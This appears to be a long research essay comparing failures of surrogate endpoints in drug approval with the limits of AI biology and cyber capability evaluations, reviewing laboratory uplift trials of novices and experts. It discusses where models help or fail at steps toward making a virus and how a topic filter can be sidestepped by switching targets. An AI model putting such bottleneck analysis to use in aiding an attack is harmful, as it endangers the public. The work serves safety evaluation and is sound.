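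METR's post proposes a continuous trial that recruits new participants and adds new models as they appear, which would partly address the speed of change. The post limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to a meaningful degree, because a few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

Each new trial could also test the line before being added to it. Researchers would publish the uplift they predict from the benchmark scores, then compare it with the result, much as the SABRE team checked whether romosozumab fell within the predicted range. The laboratory trial collected forecasts in advance, and its result surprised most of the biologists and professional forecasters who made them. If a new model's uplift fell above the predicted range, developers would have reason to stop relying on low scores until researchers had refitted the line.

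## How surrogate endpoints misled drug regulators

Researchers can refit the line relating benchmark scores to help when a new AI model gives more help than its score predicted, but when a new drug breaks the pattern between a surrogate endpoint and patients' health, patients may already be taking it. In a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming described a trial of Epogen in patients with kidney failure. Epogen makes the body produce more red blood cells, which these patients lack. The trial compared the standard dose with a higher one meant to raise their haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, to normal.

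In both groups, each 10-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so researchers could have expected it to cut deaths by at least 25 per cent, but deaths rose by 30 per cent.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it by three facts that hold together. If S is the surrogate and T the final outcome, both scored so that higher is better, then

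effect of treatment on S > 0

association between S and T > 0

effect of treatment on T < 0

The Epogen result has two possible explanations. The extra red cells may have protected patients while the drug harmed them in some other way. In that case the other harm must have been large, because

1.30 / 0.75 ≈ 1.73

which means that it raised the death rate by about 73 per cent. Fleming attributes the excess deaths at least partly to blood clots. Alternatively, the extra red cells may have protected nobody. Healthier patients may simply respond better to the drug and also live longer, which would produce the same association within each group.

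### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In 1996, Fleming and his fellow biostatistician David DeMets published a paper that sorted such failures by cause. The table describes their diagrams, which the Institute of Medicine reprints.

| Way of failing | Causal diagram | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander surrogate | The disease changes the surrogate and, separately, causes the final outcome. The treatment changes only the surrogate. | Researchers see a benefit that does not exist |
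| One path of several | The disease causes the final outcome through the surrogate and through other paths. The treatment acts only on the path through the surrogate. | They overestimate the benefit |
| Bypassed surrogate | The disease again has several paths. The treatment acts on one that does not run through the surrogate. | They miss a real benefit |
| Off-target effect | The treatment also changes the final outcome directly, by a route that has nothing to do with the disease. | They miss a harm, or an extra benefit |

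Fleming gives an example from HIV of a surrogate that predicts an outcome without helping to cause it. Pregnant women with low CD4 counts are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, but raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission.

A surrogate endpoint can mislead when it tracks only one of several paths to the harm. For example, bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin live in the gut and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered instead measuring whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and a drug could clear the gut without removing that source of infection.

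A surrogate is most likely to work when it lies on the only path from the disease to the final outcome and the treatment has no other effects. Even then, it may overestimate or underestimate the benefit. Trials cannot fully confirm that a surrogate captures all of a treatment's effects on the outcome, because they measure only the net effect. Fleming points out that a drug could have a benefit and a harm that the surrogate misses but that cancel out, so the surrogate seems to predict the outcome exactly. The surrogate would then overestimate the benefit of a later drug that had only the harm.

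### Heart rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress these extra beats, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took drugs of this kind. Many researchers were so confident in the drugs that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo.

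The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from its government sponsor, patients first took the drugs openly while doctors checked the effect. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent could enter the randomised comparison, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone assigned to a drug or a placebo.

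The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 (7.7 per cent) had died, compared with 22 (3.0 per cent) of 725 taking a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

Patients on the drugs were no more likely than the others to faint, develop heart failure or need a pacemaker, so these milder problems gave no warning of the extra deaths. The investigators could not establish how the drugs caused those deaths, though Fleming classifies the case as an off-target effect.

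The FDA had approved the drugs for both mild and life-threatening rhythm disturbances. After CAST, it restricted them to life-threatening ones, as Pink Sheet's *DuPont's Ethmozine Approved for Treating Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reports. A third drug in the trial, moricizine, had raised no similar concern, so the FDA approved it, with the same restriction. The investigators kept testing moricizine against a placebo but later stopped that comparison early too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

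A congressional subcommittee later examined the approvals. Its chairman cited an estimate of up to 3,000 deaths among patients who took the two drugs for rhythm disturbances that were not life-threatening, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The estimate came from an informal survey of cardiologists, and some of those patients would have died anyway.

Documents from the hearing show that FDA staff had objected to the advertising for encainide when it went on sale in 1987. One medical officer called a brochure "totally unbalanced and unacceptable". Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, testified that the agency had trouble acting because it had approved the use the company was overemphasising. The approved context of use was too broad, which weakened the agency's position before anyone knew the drugs were killing people.

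Doctors may then have overcorrected. Even a trial that measures the final outcome has a context of use, and the investigators said they did not know whether their results applied to other kinds of patient. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, argues that treatment guidelines nevertheless extended the warning against these drugs to related ones and to other forms of heart disease, without data on either.

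### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL and tested the drug in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib.

After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 per cent and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 per cent. But these patients had heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events at a rate 25 per cent higher than patients not taking the drug, and their death rate was 58 per cent higher.

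Pfizer ended development of torcetrapib in December 2006. Earlier that week, according to Patient Care Online, a company executive had told investors that Pfizer was preparing to apply for FDA approval. No regulator had approved the drug, so it harmed only trial participants. But the FDA accepted lower LDL as a surrogate endpoint for cholesterol drugs, and torcetrapib had lowered LDL substantially, so an application based on cholesterol alone might have looked strong.

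Trials of earlier treatments had seemed to support that surrogate. Fleming describes an analysis of 50 trials in which older cholesterol treatments lowered LDL by about 10 per cent. Fewer patients died of heart disease, but more died of other causes, so overall survival did not improve. Statins, which include atorvastatin, lowered LDL by about 30 per cent, and patients taking them did live longer. Researchers could reasonably have concluded that a large enough improvement in cholesterol would save lives, but this did not hold for torcetrapib, which worked by a different mechanism.

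In the trial, torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased levels of a hormone that helps regulate it. The investigators took this as evidence of an off-target effect, but they could not rule out that the drug's way of raising HDL was itself harmful. Either way, measuring blood pressure revealed a problem that the cholesterol readings had missed.

### Fluoride and bone density

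Fluoride increased bone density more than any other osteoporosis drug of the 1980s. Eight European regulators approved it before a large enough trial had tested its effect on fractures, according to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* (Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues, 2017).

In that trial, published in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium with either sodium fluoride or a placebo for up to four years. Fluoride raised bone density by 35 per cent in the lower spine and 12 per cent at the top of the thigh bone. The women taking fluoride had 163 new spine fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

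The scan measured bone density accurately, but fluoride changed how density related to strength. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone with a different compound, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. In one part of the forearm, which consists mostly of the hard outer layer of bone, density fell by 4 per cent, and a trial that scanned only the spine would have missed the loss.

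Treatment guidelines stopped recommending fluoride. The FDA had not approved it for osteoporosis, and Pink Sheet's *Mission Pharmacal Neosten* reports that the agency was still reviewing a slow-release version some years later. The trial also damaged confidence in bone density as a surrogate endpoint in trials of every other drug. Kawaguchi notes that regulators required evidence on fractures for more than three decades, until the FDA qualified hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint in 2025.

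Sources disagree about whether this was an overreaction. The Institute for Progress argues that fluoride was an exception because it altered the chemistry of bone, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build bone or break it down. It adds that tests of bone strength in animals would now stop such a drug before it reached patients. Erviti and colleagues reject bone density as a surrogate altogether. The trials that the SABRE team later pooled support the Institute's view for the kinds of drug they covered. But that pooled evidence did not exist in 1990, so nobody could have known then that fluoride was the exception.

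### Two accelerated approvals

Bevacizumab (Avastin) attacks the blood supply of tumours. In a trial of 722 patients with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel roughly doubled the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died, from about six months to nearly twelve, but patients did not live significantly longer. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2008 because of the delay, although its advisory committee had voted five to four against.

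Two further trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. The median delay shrank to about one to three months, and neither trial showed longer survival. In November 2011 the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer, citing risks that included severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers. European regulators reviewed much the same evidence but kept the approval for breast cancer in combination with paclitaxel.

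The first trial had misled the FDA about the surrogate itself, since later trials could not reproduce the long delay in progression. Even a real delay may be a weak predictor of survival. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) discusses 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across these trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on progression and its effect on survival was only 0.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.81. The correlation for tumour shrinkage was 0.57. Both measures are taken early, so they can miss a drug's longer-term effects on the tumour.

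Voxelotor, sold as Oxbryta, is a more recent case. It treats sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells break down early and block blood vessels. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2019 because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells. In the main trial, haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre in 51 per cent of patients taking the full dose and 7 per cent of those taking a placebo.

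A later trial enrolled 236 children at higher risk of stroke. Eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. In September 2024 Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide, citing more deaths and more sickle cell pain crises. The next day, the European regulator recommended suspending the drug's licence.

Ten deaths are too few to prove that voxelotor was dangerous. If the drug had made no difference and the groups were the same size, the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two would be

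2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 11 per cent

But regulators had licensed the drug on the basis of a blood measurement, so they had no proven reduction in deaths or crises to weigh against that risk. The follow-up trial was not designed to show one either, because its main measure was the speed of blood flow to the brain, a surrogate for stroke.

Regulators can keep a surrogate for judging benefit and require separate evidence about harm. The FDA did this for type 2 diabetes, where it accepts lower blood sugar as evidence that a drug works. One blood sugar drug had damaged patients' livers, and others appeared to increase heart attacks and strokes. According to the Institute of Medicine, by 2010 the agency also required large trials before and after approval that counted cardiovascular events.

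### Interferon gamma and the missed benefit

Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, serious infections because their white blood cells cannot make superoxide, a chemical that helps kill bacteria. *Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases*, a review of treatments, recounts that researchers tried interferon gamma as a treatment because it made cells in a dish produce more superoxide.

Researchers testing interferon gamma planned to judge it by how well patients' white cells killed bacteria in the laboratory. They were reluctant to run a trial that counted infections, because it would mean giving half the children three placebo injections a week. But they worried that the laboratory measure might mislead them, so they ran that trial. Early results showed 70 per cent fewer serious infections with interferon gamma, but no effect on bacterial killing.

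If the researchers had kept to their original plan, they would have abandoned a drug that worked. The FDA licensed it for the disease in 1990. Fleming suggests that the drug may kill bacteria at a level too low for the test to detect, or help antibiotics get into cells. Researchers were still studying the explanation in 2025, when *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function* examined how the drug might help white cells work better while leaving the underlying genetic defect largely unchanged.

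Errors of this kind are probably more common than the published record shows. Later trials may reveal that a drug sold because it improved a surrogate does not help patients, but developers usually drop a drug that fails on a surrogate, so nobody learns whether it would have helped.

### How often later trials confirm a benefit

These cases became well known because they went badly, so they do not show how often surrogates fail. Accelerated approvals give a better idea, since each one commits the company to a later trial. In a 2024 JAMA study, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43 per cent).

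Of the 46 accelerated approvals, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still awaiting a decision. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to lengthen or improve life, so the FDA converted at least nine without that proof. Among 48 conversions over a longer period, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on a delay in progression. Delayed progression is itself a surrogate, so the confirmatory trials for those 21 had used one surrogate to confirm another.

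Defenders of accelerated approval reply that these figures leave out the patients the policy helped. In 2018, FDA researchers led by Julia Beaver reviewed the first 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer. For 55 per cent of the 93 approved uses, the required trials had confirmed a benefit by the FDA's standards, after a median of 3.4 years. Many people with advanced cancer would have died before then. Only 5 per cent had been withdrawn, though 40 per cent still lacked a completed trial.

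The two studies differ partly because the FDA counts some surrogates as confirmation and Liu and colleagues do not. A simple calculation shows how much early access can be worth even by the stricter standard. If 43 drugs in 100 help and the other 57 do harm, early approval benefits patients overall as long as

average gain from a helpful drug > (57 / 43) × average loss from a harmful one

or about 1.3 times the loss. This is a harsh test, because many of the 57 may do nothing or may yet prove helpful. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, the defenders have a strong case. It was much weaker for the heart rhythm drugs, since many of the people who took them had mild symptoms or none and had little to gain from getting them sooner.

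The argument also relies on someone finding the harmful drugs and removing them, which now happens faster. According to Liu and colleagues, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. Also, patients who take an unproven drug for a fatal disease accept the risk because they might benefit, whereas the victims of an attack carried out with an AI model would not have agreed to the risk.

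### The same failures in capability evaluations

None of these medical works discusses AI, so applying their diagrams to evaluations is an inference.

Scores on a biology benchmark may rise alongside the risk of an attack without measuring anything that contributes to it. Newer models score higher partly because they are better at almost everything, so scores can climb for years even if a lack of laboratory skill still stops novices. The more dangerous mistake is to trust a score that a developer has lowered on purpose, for example by removing virology papers from the training data. The lower score would be reassuring only if attackers had needed the missing knowledge from the model. They may be able to find it in a textbook and use the model for something else, such as working out why an experiment failed. Researchers could check by running an uplift trial with two versions of the same model,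 one trained with the papers and one without. If the scores differed widely but the uplift did not, the knowledge tested by the benchmark would not be what makes the model useful to attackers.

An evaluation that covers one step of many can greatly overstate how much a model adds to the chance of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of writing a workable plan from 10 to 80 per cent, and that 1 per cent of people with a workable plan can carry it out. The chance of completing both steps is then

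without the model: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per cent

with the model: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8 per cent

The test shows a gain of 70 percentage points, while the chance of success rises by 0.7 points. The chance of success is still eight times higher than before.

In Fleming and DeMets's diagram, a disease can kill by any of several paths, whereas an attacker has to complete every step. The diagram fits safeguards more closely. A filter that blocks questions about one virus resembles a drug that clears bacteria only from the gut, because the attacker can choose another virus. A developer who tests the filter only on the virus it was built for will overestimate the protection.

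An evaluation can also miss the route by which harm occurs, just as the test of bacterial killing didn't measure however interferon gamma helped patients. Suppose a developer measures cyber capability with capture-the-flag exercises, but the model is mainly useful to criminals for writing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. The score would stay flat while break-ins increased. This kind of failure hides a danger in AI, rather than a benefit as in medicine. Evaluators could catch some of these routes by giving volunteers a goal, letting them use the model however they like, and recording what they use it for.

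Finally, releasing a model can affect both attack and defence, which resembles a drug's off-target effect. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its effect on harm depends on whether attackers or defenders get it first and how quickly companies install repairs. Two models with the same score could therefore have opposite effects, and withholding the higher-scoring of two models might leave defenders worse off. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure suggests that tracking measurements outside the main test could partly address this problem. For such a model, these could include how long companies take to install a repair and how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public.

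## Biology: test scores against results in the laboratory

Researchers have done more in biology than in any other field to check an evaluation against the steps that follow it. In 2025 they tested OpenAI's o3 and other models of its generation on benchmark questions, with novices doing tasks on a computer, and with novices working in a laboratory. The people and tasks differed, but the models were similar enough to show roughly how well a high score at one step carried over to the next.

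### The virology test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems. Its harder format requires picking every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed about once in 16 tries. Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent. They could look up anything but could not ask a model or a colleague. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a personal post published by METR (2026).

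Later models scored even higher. Anthropic reports 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Claude Mythos 5, released that June, scored 56 per cent, so scores may be nearing the test's ceiling. Anthropic treats any score above the virologists' average as notable, and all three models scored well above it.

Under the invented statement for a virology benchmark, a developer could release a model without biological filters only if it scored below the average practising virologist. The statement does not specify how much danger a higher score indicates. Batalis (2026) cautions in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that finding errors added to a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. A written question already describes the problem, whereas a person at the bench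 has to notice what went wrong and explain it.

### Novices on screen

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get this expertise from the models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer computing tasks, usually one each. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

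Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The comparison probably favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The experts also had no model, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with one, which matters to anyone worried about misuse by trained biologists.

The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people produced the written results, and everyone knew whether they had a model. The researchers say that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. But this also gave participants without a model little reason to persist with a hard question. On a long virology task, however, the researchers may have reduced the uplift by giving both groups the published paper that described the method, so participants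 without a model did not have to find it.

None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference. If on-screen uplift were a good surrogate for success in the laboratory, novices with the same models should have done much better there too.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Its 153 volunteers had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

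Hong and colleagues report that the organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and volunteers had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All volunteers had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

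The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, since someone who fails any of them cannot make the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
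| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80 against 62 per cent). But that analysis excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

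Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the same result in 22 independent tests would be, because a few able people in one group would raise its rate at every step they reached. In a statistical model that allowed for how far each person got, the probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

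After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, which suggested that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The top of that interval is just below the bottom of the interval in the on-screen study, 2.63. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the advantage people had on screen did not carry over to laboratory work.

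### What the trial could detect

The trial was too small for a result of 5.2 against 6.6 per cent to show that models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, far higher than either group achieved. With so few successes, one or two people could change the result.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for the group without models they were

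0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.07

Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, and tripling them would raise it to about 17 per cent. The trial would have missed the smaller rise nearly two times in three. A developer who could not tolerate that much uplift cannot treat the result as proof of safety.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The pooled analysis of the three core tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of participants succeeded without models, the top of that interval would mean a success rate of 15 to 16 per cent with them. The trial also settled a disagreement about how well novices do without models. METR points out that if a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, for example, people will have a baseline to compare it with.

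The main result also depends on an unusual group of people. Volunteers had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core tasks came down to two hard ones. If success at one had no bearing on success at the other, the share of people managing both would have been

with models: 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 3 per cent

without models: 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 2 per cent

The actual shares were two to three times higher, presumably because the same few capable people succeeded at both. A model that mainly helped average volunteers get from an early step to a middle one would barely have affected the main result.

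Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress still matters because someone who reaches a late step may be more likely to finish eventually. They are treating partial progress as a surrogate for completion, and their own results are a reason to doubt that surrogate. In assembling DNA, the group with models was ahead at every step except the last. Eight weeks may have been too short for the early lead to result in more completions, or the models may not have helped with the last step.

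The trial also left out buying equipment and combining the tasks into one continuous project, so it could not have shown whether models are good at helping with either.

### Hands-on skill as the barrier

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and is learned mostly by doing. Someone can read about keeping cells free of contamination and still contaminate them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

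Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the models, because the estimated effect of heavier use ranged from a moderate disadvantage to nearly tripling the odds of success, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

SecureBio scientists dispute how much protection tacit knowledge offers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that some dangerous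 outcomes may not require it.

Their evidence is that a great many people acquire basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. But most of those students had teachers, so the figures show that people can learn the skills when taught. The trial tested whether a model could take the teacher's place.

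The trial gives both sides some support. More than half of the volunteers without models learned to grow human cells, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. So novices with a search engine could learn at least one skill that people usually learn from a mentor. But in both groups, fewer than one in five people succeeded at each of the other two core tasks. Those low rates could reflect poor technique or poor planning, and the original analysis could not easily separate the two.

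### Wrong advice as the barrier

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, tried to separate them using the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. This part of the task happens entirely on screen, so a capable model should be able to help with it.

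In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed which pieces they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People with models |
|---|---|
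| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. On the original count, the figure would have been 12 of 56 (21 per cent).

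The correction changes the explanation for the trial's result, but people with models still did no better at this task than people without them. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, and that people with models requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The reanalysis shows how many of the later failures could have started with the choice of materials.

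It also allows a rough estimate of what might have happened with better advice. If all 60 people had followed a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the number of successes would have been

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25

or 32 per cent of the whole group, compared with 18 per cent of those without models. That is probably too high. People who got a workable plan out of a 2025 model may have been more careful than the rest, and careful people do better at the bench as well. If none of the other 31 could have done the practical work, the rate would have stayed at 16 per cent. The truth probably lies between those figures, which leaves room for anything from no uplift to a large one. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

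Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the volunteers, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They suggest a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for DNA assembly, but the evidence that the newer models are better still comes from on-screen tests rather than laboratory work. Nobody yet knows how many volunteers would succeed if they had a workable plan from the start, or what would stop them next. SecureBio has a stake in the answer because it helped build the virology test, although the central finding comes from notebooks kept during a trial that another organisation ran.

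The two explanations are compatible, since 17 people had a workable plan and still failed, but they have different consequences for the next model. Better text may do little for people who lack laboratory skills, but a new release can correct a wrong piece of advice immediately. If one mistake stops most users, a model's score could rise for years with no effect in the laboratory, and then uplift could jump once the model gets that point right. A straight line fitted to the results of older models would not predict the jump.

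A third possibility is that people had not learned to use the models well, which would also explain why models alone often beat assisted novices in the on-screen study. If so, the laboratory trial measured what novices could do with the models that summer, and someone with more practice or better software might have gained more. METR adds in its post that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

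The reanalysis also suggests a better kind of benchmark, in which testers give a new model the questions that volunteers actually typed, including the vague ones, and check whether it gets the decisive choices right. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had already made a similar recommendation in 2025, that researchers use large trials to find where uplift occurs and then build benchmarks around those points. Such a benchmark would be closer to real use than questions written by experts, but testers would still need to check it against a new trial.

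### A task of the right difficulty

That proposal came out of a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use the internet and o1, an older OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished the work, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with the model and two without it had made the protein. Even the larger difference on the first attempt could easily be luck. If the model made no difference, and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, the chance that at least three of them would be in the group with the model is

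(50 + 5) / 210 ≈ 26 per cent

Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike. The researchers concluded that most people could do the task without a model, so the task left little room to measure uplift. The larger trial had the opposite problem, because its main outcome was so hard that almost nobody achieved it.

The success rate without a model strongly affects what a trial can detect. Suppose a model doubles the success rate, and each group has about 77 people. If 6.6 per cent succeed without the model, the expected difference between the groups is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers will often miss the effect. If 30 per cent succeed without the model, it is nearly four times its standard error, and they will almost always find the effect.

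A moderately difficult task would therefore give a clearer answer, but it would be less like what an attacker has to do. The Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing a long procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would measure uplift at each stage more precisely, though researchers would then have to work out the uplift for the whole procedure from the separate results.

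Watching people work also revealed a problem that a written test would probably have missed. In an early version of the pilot, volunteers used a model that could see and talk to them through a device, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some of its answers were long enough to slow people down.

### Testing experts

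Both laboratory trials tested novices, but experts may be the more important group to test. Experts can do the practical work, ask precise questions and discard bad advice, so a model's mistakes are less likely to stop them. Anthropic found a similar pattern in chemistry tests of Mythos 5, where people with more scientific expertise benefited more from the model.

There is also a case for novices. Far more people lack laboratory training than have it, so a small uplift could add up to more risk in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that for every expert who would attempt an attack there are 10,000 novices who would. If a model raises the expert's chance of success by five percentage points and each novice's by a thousandth of a point, the expected number of extra attacks is

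expert: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

novices: 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1

The novices would add twice as much risk, but no trial could detect an effect that small. A trial of experts might detect a gain of five points, so experts may be the better group to test even if novices pose the larger danger. However, a trial of experts would not measure how much novices gained.

The evidence on experts so far comes from written tasks rather than laboratory work. To evaluate Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the attempt fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 among ten people using Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than six people with only the internet.

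Mythos Preview also scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the virology test, so the benchmark and the uplift trial ranked the two models the same way, but two models are far too few to establish a relationship. Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than Opus 4.6, though the people using it had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work.

A procedure with fewer errors is not necessarily more likely to succeed. Even the best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors, so none would have worked if followed exactly. The drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 improves the chance of success only if someone can find and fix the remaining errors at the bench, which an expert might do and a novice probably could not. Anthropic adds that even a perfect procedure would be hard to carry out.

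In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Mythos 5 that paired each of six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with someone skilled at using models. Each pair designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams took 16 hours.

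Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but no team worked without the model, so nobody measured how large the advantage would have been. With only six teams, chance is also a plausible explanation, because non-specialists would take both of the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. In a separate trial, five teams used Mythos 5 to draw up plans for a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

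The newest results come from a similar exercise in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Yet graders had given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because the teams had a different task, the drop from 72.5 days to 15 does not mean that the models got worse. Time saved can serve as a common scale only if the task stays the same.

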